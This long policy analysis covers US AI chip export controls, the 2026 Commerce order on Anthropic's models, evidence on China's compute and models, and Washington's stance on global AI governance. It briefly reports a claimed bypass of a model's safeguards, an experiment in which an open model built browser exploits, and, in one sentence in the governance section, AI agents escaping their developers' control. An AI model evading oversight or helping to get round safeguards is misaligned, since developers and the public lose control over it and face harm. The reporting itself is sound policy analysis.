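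The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule would have required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, with exceptions that depended on three tiers of countries:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, faced no caps on the chips they could buy.
- Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced a default cap of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and approved data-centre operators could obtain more.
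- China and the other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial.

The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed AI models on the control list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The administration wanted to keep the most powerful AI systems in the United States and allied countries and to stop China from getting computing power through third countries. The strongest argument for the caps was that officials cannot trace every chip, so they should limit how many reach countries from which chips are likely to be diverted.

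Companies and partner governments protested. A cap treats well-governed and careless countries alike, and a government that cannot count on American chips has a reason to look for Chinese ones. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation".

BIS left the text in place but did not enforce it. Morrison Foerster notes that this left exporters unsure which parts still reflected official policy. On 26 February 2026, White House reviewers received a replacement called "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). BIS had earlier promised a "more streamlined framework" for sending American AI technology abroad. But the rule it published in November 2026 formally cancelled the worldwide licence requirement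 without replacing it with a worldwide system of country caps.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration at first tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, citing the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement covered any chip with the H20's memory or link speeds, which the TPP test did not measure.

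In July 2025 the government reversed course and told Nvidia that it would grant licences. Officials argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The following month Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee for the government, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under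 the TPP limit, at about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed it, with the B200 at about 36,000.

The applicant must meet several conditions:

- The sale must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
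- An independent laboratory in the United States must check samples from each shipment before export.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would ["strengthen the American technology ecosystem"]. The supply conditions address the concern that American buyers might have to wait while chips went to China. They do less to address the main security objection, that each H200 gives China more computing power even if no American buyer has to wait. The volume limit rises with American sales, so it preserves a US lead but sets no fixed cap on how much China may receive.

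Only exports from the United States qualify. A direct shipment from another country to China still faces a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). One likely reason is that routing chips through the United States lets the government collect revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a chip sent from Taiwan to an American laboratory can incur an import duty on arrival. On 14 January 2026, the day before the new rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on imports of certain chips with similar specifications.

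### The order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

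An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government acted after another company claimed to have got past Mythos's safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the concern was that users could then find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. They wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

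The order is no longer in force. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). S&P Global describes the reversal as partial, which fits the 26 June letter better than the 30 June announcement.

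The legal basis for Lutnick's "is informed" letter remains doubtful. Such letters let BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without publishing a general rule. But someone who types a question into an AI model receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the government's best argument, which rests on distillation. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might amount to handing over the technology.

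The essay argues that this is a considerable stretch. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the EAR do not treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. BIS had said in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority.

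The critics have the better reading of the existing rules, though the security concern was real. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The law firm objects to the scope of the order, which relied on a provision about countries such as China and Russia but shut out every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. The November 2026 rule deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights from the control list. That removed one existing basis for controlling models but did not settle whether BIS could send another letter.

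### The dispute in Washington

The November 2026 rule came out during a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. US prosecutors were examining whether Megaspeed had helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, which the company denied. Huang has denied sharing sensitive information, and Nvidia reinstated him later in November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

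The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, wrote the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their regulations, and the wording suggests that BIS, which had defended H200 sales to China ten months earlier, wanted to distance itself from the rule.

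The new rule also avoids part of the legal problem with the Anthropic order. It requires a licence for chips going into a data centre, which are plainly goods, instead of treating each customer's remote use as an export. The rule is easier to contest where it applies to data centres that already have their chips. Those that were providing Chinese companies computing power above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster also questions the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal.

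Chip companies have consistently wanted looser controls. Their best argument is that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and the revenue to improve their products, while sales keep Chinese programmers using American hardware and software. Security officials and their allies in Congress reply that China is trying to replace American chips anyway, so sales would give it more computing power now without ending that effort. Both arguments depend on how quickly Chinese firms can produce good chips in large numbers.

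In 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The act would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling to China. The January 2026 rule includes a milder version of this requirement in its supply conditions.

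Congress continued to press the administration in 2026. In May the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). In September leading Senate Democrats criticised Trump's approach to chips as he met China's president, Xi Jinping (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). But the dispute does not follow party lines, since Republicans have sponsored some of the toughest proposals.

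Three other bills are now part of the House's final text of the defence bill, which a senior Republican released on 8 December 2026:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips of Blackwell's calibre to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The package would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips in order to combat smuggling.
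- The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told Shepardson and Freifeld (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026) that the text would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. He said that legislators had softened the MATCH Act. It would still ban the use of US technology in several advanced chipmaking tools that suppliers can currently sell to China.

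The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's version gave the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The options included software that checks a chip's location and periodic inspections of the buyer's site. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out that a smuggler could prepare for an inspection announced in advance. The bill neither required nor forbade surprise visits, so its effect would depend largely on how the department applied it.

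By 9 December the House had not voted on the defence bill, and none of the three measures was law. The 18-month ban would at first change little for Blackwell chips, because BIS already refuses by default to license them for China. But it would stop the president from relaxing that policy by regulation, as Trump had done for the H200.

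## What the chip controls have achieved

People arguing over whether the US chip controls work often mix up four questions: whether China has fewer advanced chips, whether its AI models are behind, whether its own chip industry has grown faster, and whether the controls have hindered its military. Answering one does not settle the others, since China could be short of chips and still build excellent models.

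### How much computing power China has

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Since 2022, about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States, a ratio of about seven to one, according to *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage a little higher, at nine to one.

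The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tight controls, reported that three Chinese companies had legally ordered more than 1.3 million H20s. By total processing performance, that many H20s equal about 195,000 H100s. US policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025, so the number delivered may be quite different.

Estimates of Chinese production centre on Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an Epoch AI analysis, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Combining the gaps in number and performance, they conclude that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia in 2026.

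The Institute for Progress has a lower estimate, cited in David Feith's paper for the Hudson Institute, that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, against 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch's figures imply about 210,000 for Huawei, which is still only about 3 per cent of the American total.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on and around its buildings and estimated the power available for servers from the heat these units could remove. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips the servers contained. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.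 The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Because the method relies partly on the sales estimates, it can only partly check them.

Smuggling is harder to measure. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards. Because Nvidia has a strong incentive to play smuggling down, his admission is good evidence that it happens, but not of how much.

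In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. According to City Journal, they expect smuggling to become China's main way of acquiring AI compute. The magazine adds that the hardware seized in a single smuggling case is typically worth more than BIS's entire annual enforcement budget, and that the Trump administration has requested a 77 per cent increase in the bureau's total budget.

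The largest unknown is the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, much of it legally before the November 2026 rule. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch's estimate that the main American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. After subtracting what American AI labs rent, it concludes that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million. If about 10 per cent of the 20 million is in China, the rented amount could be anything from a third of the domestic stock to more than four times it. The upper figure is the maximum possible, and the true number is probably well below it, but a comparison that counts only chips inside China could miss much of the computing power Chinese companies use.

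Recent prices suggest that the controls make chips scarce in China. In early November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million and that Nvidia was imposing a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips. Later that month, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that, after the new US rule took effect, B300 rental prices in Asia fell and data centres there looked for American customers. Rents can also fall because new data centres open, and a week is a short time to judge a rule. But if Chinese buyers were losing access, we would expect smuggled chips to become more expensive while chips abroad became cheaper, as happened here.

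### How far behind Chinese models are

The most recent measurement covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

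The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, was 130 days behind at its release, and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. On these figures, Chinese developers did not fall further behind between January 2025 and November 2026. But Washington loosened some chip controls in that period and tightened others, so the trend does not test the effect of steadily stricter rules. Comparisons across years also need some caution, because every test reflects the period in which it was made. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging all past models by a single set of tests for this reason.

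The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an Epoch AI index of hacking-related tests and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch published the figure in October 2026, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general gap at about four months on two other measures.

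These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they do not isolate the effect of the chip controls. Chip access cannot explain the whole gap, because Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, yet its Ergo, the best open-weight model from an American company, was further behind than Kimi. Ergo trailed the closed models by 177 days on Raschka's measure.

Other causes push the figures in different directions:

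- Chinese developers have less money. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, blamed their shortage of compute on both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.
- They still use American chips. China's top developers relied mainly on Nvidia, according to Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI. After Kimi K3 appeared, US officials began to map how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported. The model gap therefore shows what China can do under controls with holes in them.
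- Some may also learn from American models through distillation, which narrows the gap without extra chips. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt this as well as tighten the chip rules.
- American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real gap could be larger.

Test scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. If a chip shortage forced a Chinese developer to turn away customers, its model's scores would stay the same.

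### Whether the controls have sped up China's chip industry

Huawei's sales have become large. By the end of March 2026 it had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B, according to the estimates that Cottier and Bye used. Some of its chips contained parts that TSMC had made in breach of US controls, so these sales overstate what Chinese factories can produce alone.

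The controls may have made the industry grow faster. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026), a law journal article, argues that the restrictions often boost China's self-reliance and its research. The mechanism is plausible, since a company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to look for a Chinese supplier. But the United States also restricts the machines that Chinese factories need, and these equipment controls have the opposite effect, because they limit how many good chips Huawei can make for the customers it gains from the chip controls.

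For now the limit on production seems to matter more. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because it lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Somala and Bye think Chinese replacements for these machines will probably not arrive until after 2030. Huawei is working around the problem. It can make chips larger, which raises costs and the number of defects, and design them for calculations with shorter numbers, which take less silicon.

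Huawei also plans to link 8,192 chips in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's tightly connected racks. All the chips in an Nvidia rack can communicate with each other at full speed, whereas the more distant chips in Huawei's system have slower connections. Huawei's most ambitious idea is to stack layers of circuits on top of each other, but this will not reach its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same in 2028. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind in both performance and total output until 2030, though an early breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking machines would make this forecast wrong.

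### The Chinese military

There appears to be no public measurement of whether the controls have slowed China's armed forces, although slowing them is one of the controls' main official purposes. Senators from both parties treated the danger as obvious at the December hearing. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senators' concern explains why the subject matters to Congress, but it is not evidence of whether the controls have worked.

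National compute totals are a poor measure of a military's access to AI. A government can give its armed forces priority for scarce chips, so civilian companies might bear most of a shortage. Many military uses also require running a model, which takes far less compute than training one, and anyone can download a good open-weight model. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. At that price, chip controls would not stop a military hacking unit from doing the same.

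The controls could matter more if an army needed AI on a very large scale, such as to run huge numbers of agents at once. Parrack argues that an advantage in compute would let the United States deploy more AI workers across its economy and, if needed, its military. A serious assessment would have to establish which chips Chinese military laboratories use and which projects they have delayed or dropped, but most of that information is secret.

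### The case for controls

Supporters of the controls first argue that every stage of AI development needs compute. A lab needs chips for the experiments that show how to train a model, thousands of chips for the training itself, and more chips to serve each customer. A country with a ninth of the compute can do less of all three. Parrack adds that as AI systems take over more research, extra chips increasingly amount to extra researchers, because a lab can use them to run more AI workers in parallel.

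The strongest testimony for this argument comes from the chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Institute for Progress quotes him as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He may have had reasons to stress the ban, such as encouraging Chinese officials to support domestic chips, but his remark fits Chan's account of start-ups short of compute.

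Critics can answer that China needs only enough chips to match the leading training runs, not as many as the United States has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares this with nuclear deterrence, where a smaller arsenal can be sufficient. It argued that China had enough chips to match the leading American runs, which then used about 100,000, and might keep pace as they grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. It also predicts that training a single leading model by 2030 will take millions of chips. The requirement is already growing. Cottier and Bye's figures put the computing power of Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100s, and that of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia below that of the 100,000 chips used in the earlier runs.

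The value of a temporary lead depends partly on how AI develops. The research firm Rhodium Group's December 2026 study, *Recursive Self-Denial*, describes a split over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think this could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, so even an extra year or two of lead might be valuable. Jensen Huang and his allies see it as an ordinary step in AI development. They think a short delay for China is worth little, and that lasting Chinese dependence on American chips would be worth more.

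### The case against, and the replies

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute but argues that this matters less than it used to. Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and more efficient use of memory. DeepSeek released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors, despite having fewer advanced chips.

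Supporters of the controls reply that efficiency helps everyone. An American lab that learns a more efficient method can apply it to many more chips than a Chinese lab has, and finding new methods takes experiments, which also use compute. This argument seems right for a contest over the most powerful model. It is less convincing if China only needs models good enough for a particular purpose, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that purpose requires. Chatham House also argues that countries benefit from spreading AI through their economies, often with small models. But millions of people using small models still need a lot of chips in total.

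The second complaint is that restricted chips still get through. Chatham House thinks the grey market is growing faster than the authorities' ability to contain it. Supporters answer that a leaky control still raises prices and that the government has barely tried to enforce this one. The Commerce Department showed it can act on 23 November 2026, when it placed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on a restricted list. But it did so only after months of delay and a public scandal, so the listing is only modest evidence that enforcement will now be better.

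Chip companies worry most about lost sales, which would reduce their revenue and the loyalty of Chinese programmers. The Institute for Progress replies that when demand exceeds what factories can make, a chip sold to China is one that a customer in the United States or elsewhere does not get. Nvidia would then lose little revenue by obeying a ban. This is a good answer during a shortage, but it would fail if supply caught up with demand. It also does not address the loss of Chinese programmers, who might not come back.

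The last objection is that controls help to create the Chinese competitor they are meant to hold back. Rhodium Group's scenarios give an idea of what is at stake. They show how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms, including what those firms rent abroad:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
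| Looser: China rents through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter: less smuggling and renting, no H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If US policy does not affect how fast Chinese chipmaking grows, the tighter policy leaves the United States further ahead whether that growth is fast or slow. Critics dispute that assumption. If tighter controls caused the fast growth and looser ones would have kept it slow, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Tighter controls would still have given the United States a larger lead in 2027, and whether that is worth the lost sales depends on which side is right about timing.

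Like US security officials, the Institute for Progress replies that H200 exports would do little to slow China's efforts to replace foreign chips. The critics' claim that controls speed up those efforts is weaker if Chinese leaders would continue them under any US policy, though private Chinese companies would probably still buy better American chips whenever they could.

### What a fair test would need

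Measuring the effect of the controls requires estimating what would have happened without them, starting with how many chips Chinese companies would have bought since October 2022. They would surely have bought more, but not necessarily as many as American companies. Alibaba's investment plan averages about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of Microsoft's spending in 2025, though Alibaba might have planned to spend more if it could have bought the best chips.

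The researcher would then need to estimate how much business Huawei would have lost to Nvidia, and how that would have changed Huawei's investment. The effect of extra chips on Chinese models is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how well the labs would have used them. Comparing China before and after 2022 would not isolate the effect of the controls, because the AI boom that followed ChatGPT began within weeks of the first ones.

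Nobody seems to have published a full estimate of how the past four years would have gone without the controls. Rhodium Group comes closest, but it compares looser and tighter policies from 2026 onwards. The Institute for Progress examines what particular chip sales would add, and estimates that with chips of the H200's generation, Chinese labs could build training systems as capable as American ones for about 50 per cent more money. The estimate helps show what the H200 ban was withholding, but not how many such systems Chinese companies would have bought.

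## Why Washington rejects global governance and what it builds instead

The US government decides which foreigners may buy advanced American chips, but it opposes any international body that would set rules for AI itself. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued against such a body in three speeches, to the UN Security Council in September 2025, at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and to the Council again in September 2026. His speeches and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy, contain four claims about national sovereignty, the burden of bureaucracy, the influence of rivals and the quality of American technology.

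### National sovereignty

The New Delhi speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), contains the fullest version of the sovereignty claim. Kratsios said that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and that international efforts were either purely symbolic or sacrificed national self-determination.

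The UN's two AI bodies are closer to the symbolic end, since neither can oblige a government to do anything. The claim therefore depends on what they might become, which is why Kratsios warned the Council in September 2026 about dialogue drifting towards global governance. He has some reason to worry, because principles that states keep repeating at the UN can gain force over time. But the United States could take part and record its objections.

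Kratsios also defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology". He argued that no country can make every part of an AI system alone, so governments should buy the best parts now while their own companies develop. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of economic affairs, called a similar idea "innovation sovereignty". He told IANS and others at the Pax Silica summit that a country's sovereignty comes from its ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, not from owning every layer of the supply chain.

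This definition suits a country that sells the technology, but the premise is sound. Even Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary and a critic of the administration, writes in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone.

### The cost of bureaucracy

Kratsios argued in New Delhi that policies focused on speculative risks weaken competition, entrench large companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, saying governments had left nuclear power's potential to bring abundance unrealised for decades. But he also said rules protecting the public were necessary to earn its trust, and he wanted national governments to write them sector by sector.

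The point about large companies has some merit, since big firms can afford compliance staff more easily than small ones, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those asking the Security Council for common standards. The nuclear comparison is weaker support for his argument. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, used it to argue the opposite at the September 2026 meeting. According to ABC News, he said the world must regulate AI, as it did the atom, to get the most from it.

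The administration's view of the risks has been inconsistent. In September 2025 Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", as CSIS records. A year later, after AI agents had escaped their developers' control, he told the Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development", which rejects a pause but accepts that the worries may be justified. President Trump was blunter that month, calling the existential threat a "hoax" on social media and telling the General Assembly that international oversight was a "globalist scheme", according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

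### Rivals and American technology

The fear that rivals will shape common rules is clearer in the Action Plan, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, than in the New Delhi speech, which does not name China. In the plan, Washington complained of codes of conduct that promoted "cultural agendas that do not align with American values" and of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. CSIS confirms that China has invested heavily in standards bodies but calls its results mixed.

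Finally, Washington claims that American technology can set the standard without a treaty. In New Delhi Kratsios called it the "gold standard" and said that a billion people used the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. Foreign companies that build on American chips and models also adopt the technical formats and safety settings that come with them. CSIS describes this as setting de facto standards by spreading the technology. This helps explain why Washington feels able to stay out of UN processes, since a government with weaker companies would have to seek influence through negotiation.

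### The earlier American record

The United States used to help write international texts on AI. In 2019, during Trump's first term, it endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and welcomed similar ones from the G20. In 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum on responsible AI use. The Biden administration then supported the declaration of the 2023 Bletchley summit and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

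The United States also led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, A/RES/78/265, adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The resolution recommended safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and covered only non-military uses. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the US ambassador to the UN, said it aimed to "build international consensus on a shared approach" to designing and using AI systems, according to an Associated Press caption in the Dumas Clarion. She linked it to the UN's 2030 development goals. In December 2024, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance and cited the resolution in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

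Washington came to reject global AI governance in stages. CSIS notes that when the United States declined to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025, officials had not yet rejected global governance outright. They did so that September. Trump's first and second administrations also took different positions, so the change is not simply a disagreement between Republicans and Democrats.

Most of the earlier texts were non-binding, like the UN resolutions that Washington now opposes, and the United States drafted one of those resolutions itself. The loss of sovereignty can therefore hardly be the whole explanation for its opposition. Washington changed its judgement of whether such texts spread American preferences or other people's.

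### Pax Silica

The main coalition the United States has built instead is Pax Silica, named after the Latin word for peace and the raw material of silicon chips. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the eighth and ninth to sign, according to the Hudson Institute (2026).

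The declaration is non-binding. Its signatories want to coordinate investment, protect sensitive technology and reduce "coercive dependencies", according to the electronics news site Evertiq (2026). A coercive dependency is reliance on a supplier that could cut off deliveries to get its way. Reliance on China for critical minerals is the obvious example.

Ten more members joined around the second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. They were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands (home of ASML) and Panama. Tanner and colleagues put the total at 24, and ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, counted 25 by August. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

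Two of the new members, Costa Rica and El Salvador, also took leading roles in the UN process, so they evidently saw no need to choose between the two.

The coalition has a small budget, the Pax Fund, which reuses money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. The money is for a digital platform that verifies shippers and the origin of goods, so that chips, AI equipment and critical minerals can pass through ports faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities will try it first, and other members may follow if it works. Although the stated purpose is speed, records of a chip's origin could also help customs officers spot smuggling.

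Even three awards of $50 million would total only $150 million. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than 4,000 times as much. The fund can pay for a customs system, but private companies or much larger public programmes would have to build the mines and factories.

Critics call Pax Silica unfocused and too centred on the United States, and note that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Jeffrey Bean reports these complaints in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Its members include most of the important places in the chip supply chain, which few other AI forums can match, but it has so far produced more signatures than projects.

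### The AI Opportunity Partnership

At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. The two lists are separate, so a country can sign the statement without joining Pax Silica. The signatories supported regulation that favours innovation, joint research on energy and minerals, and wider access to computing power, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). They also agreed to explore jointly exporting AI systems to other countries.

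The trade publication MLex, in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), describes the signatories as committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. But in the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the governments express only a "desire to pursue" an approach that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. A government could sign that and still pass a strict AI law, so the signatures are weak evidence that 34 countries share the American view of regulation.

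The statement also shows that the administration accepts some joint texts on how governments should treat AI. It wrote this one outside the UN and invited countries that were likely to agree.

Washington also makes agreements with individual countries. The Atlantic Council describes one with India, confusingly also called the AI Opportunity Partnership, which covers digital infrastructure and "pro-innovation regulation".

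### Exporting American AI as a package

Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. It promotes what officials call the full AI stack, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Foreign buyers can get these as a package instead of assembling them from many suppliers. The Commerce Department runs the programme with help from the State Department and the White House. In August 2025, Kratsios told Asia-Pacific ministers that American AI was "open for business" (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*).

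In New Delhi he said that developing countries lacked both the money to buy AI systems and the technical skill to use them well. He announced several additions to the programme, which the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists:

- The Commerce Department will include leading AI companies from partner countries in the packages, under the National Champions Initiative.
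- The Treasury is starting a fund at the World Bank, and US agencies including the Export-Import Bank have new financing programmes.
- The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, will send people with technical skills to help governments use AI in public services.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology will help industry to develop standards for AI agents.

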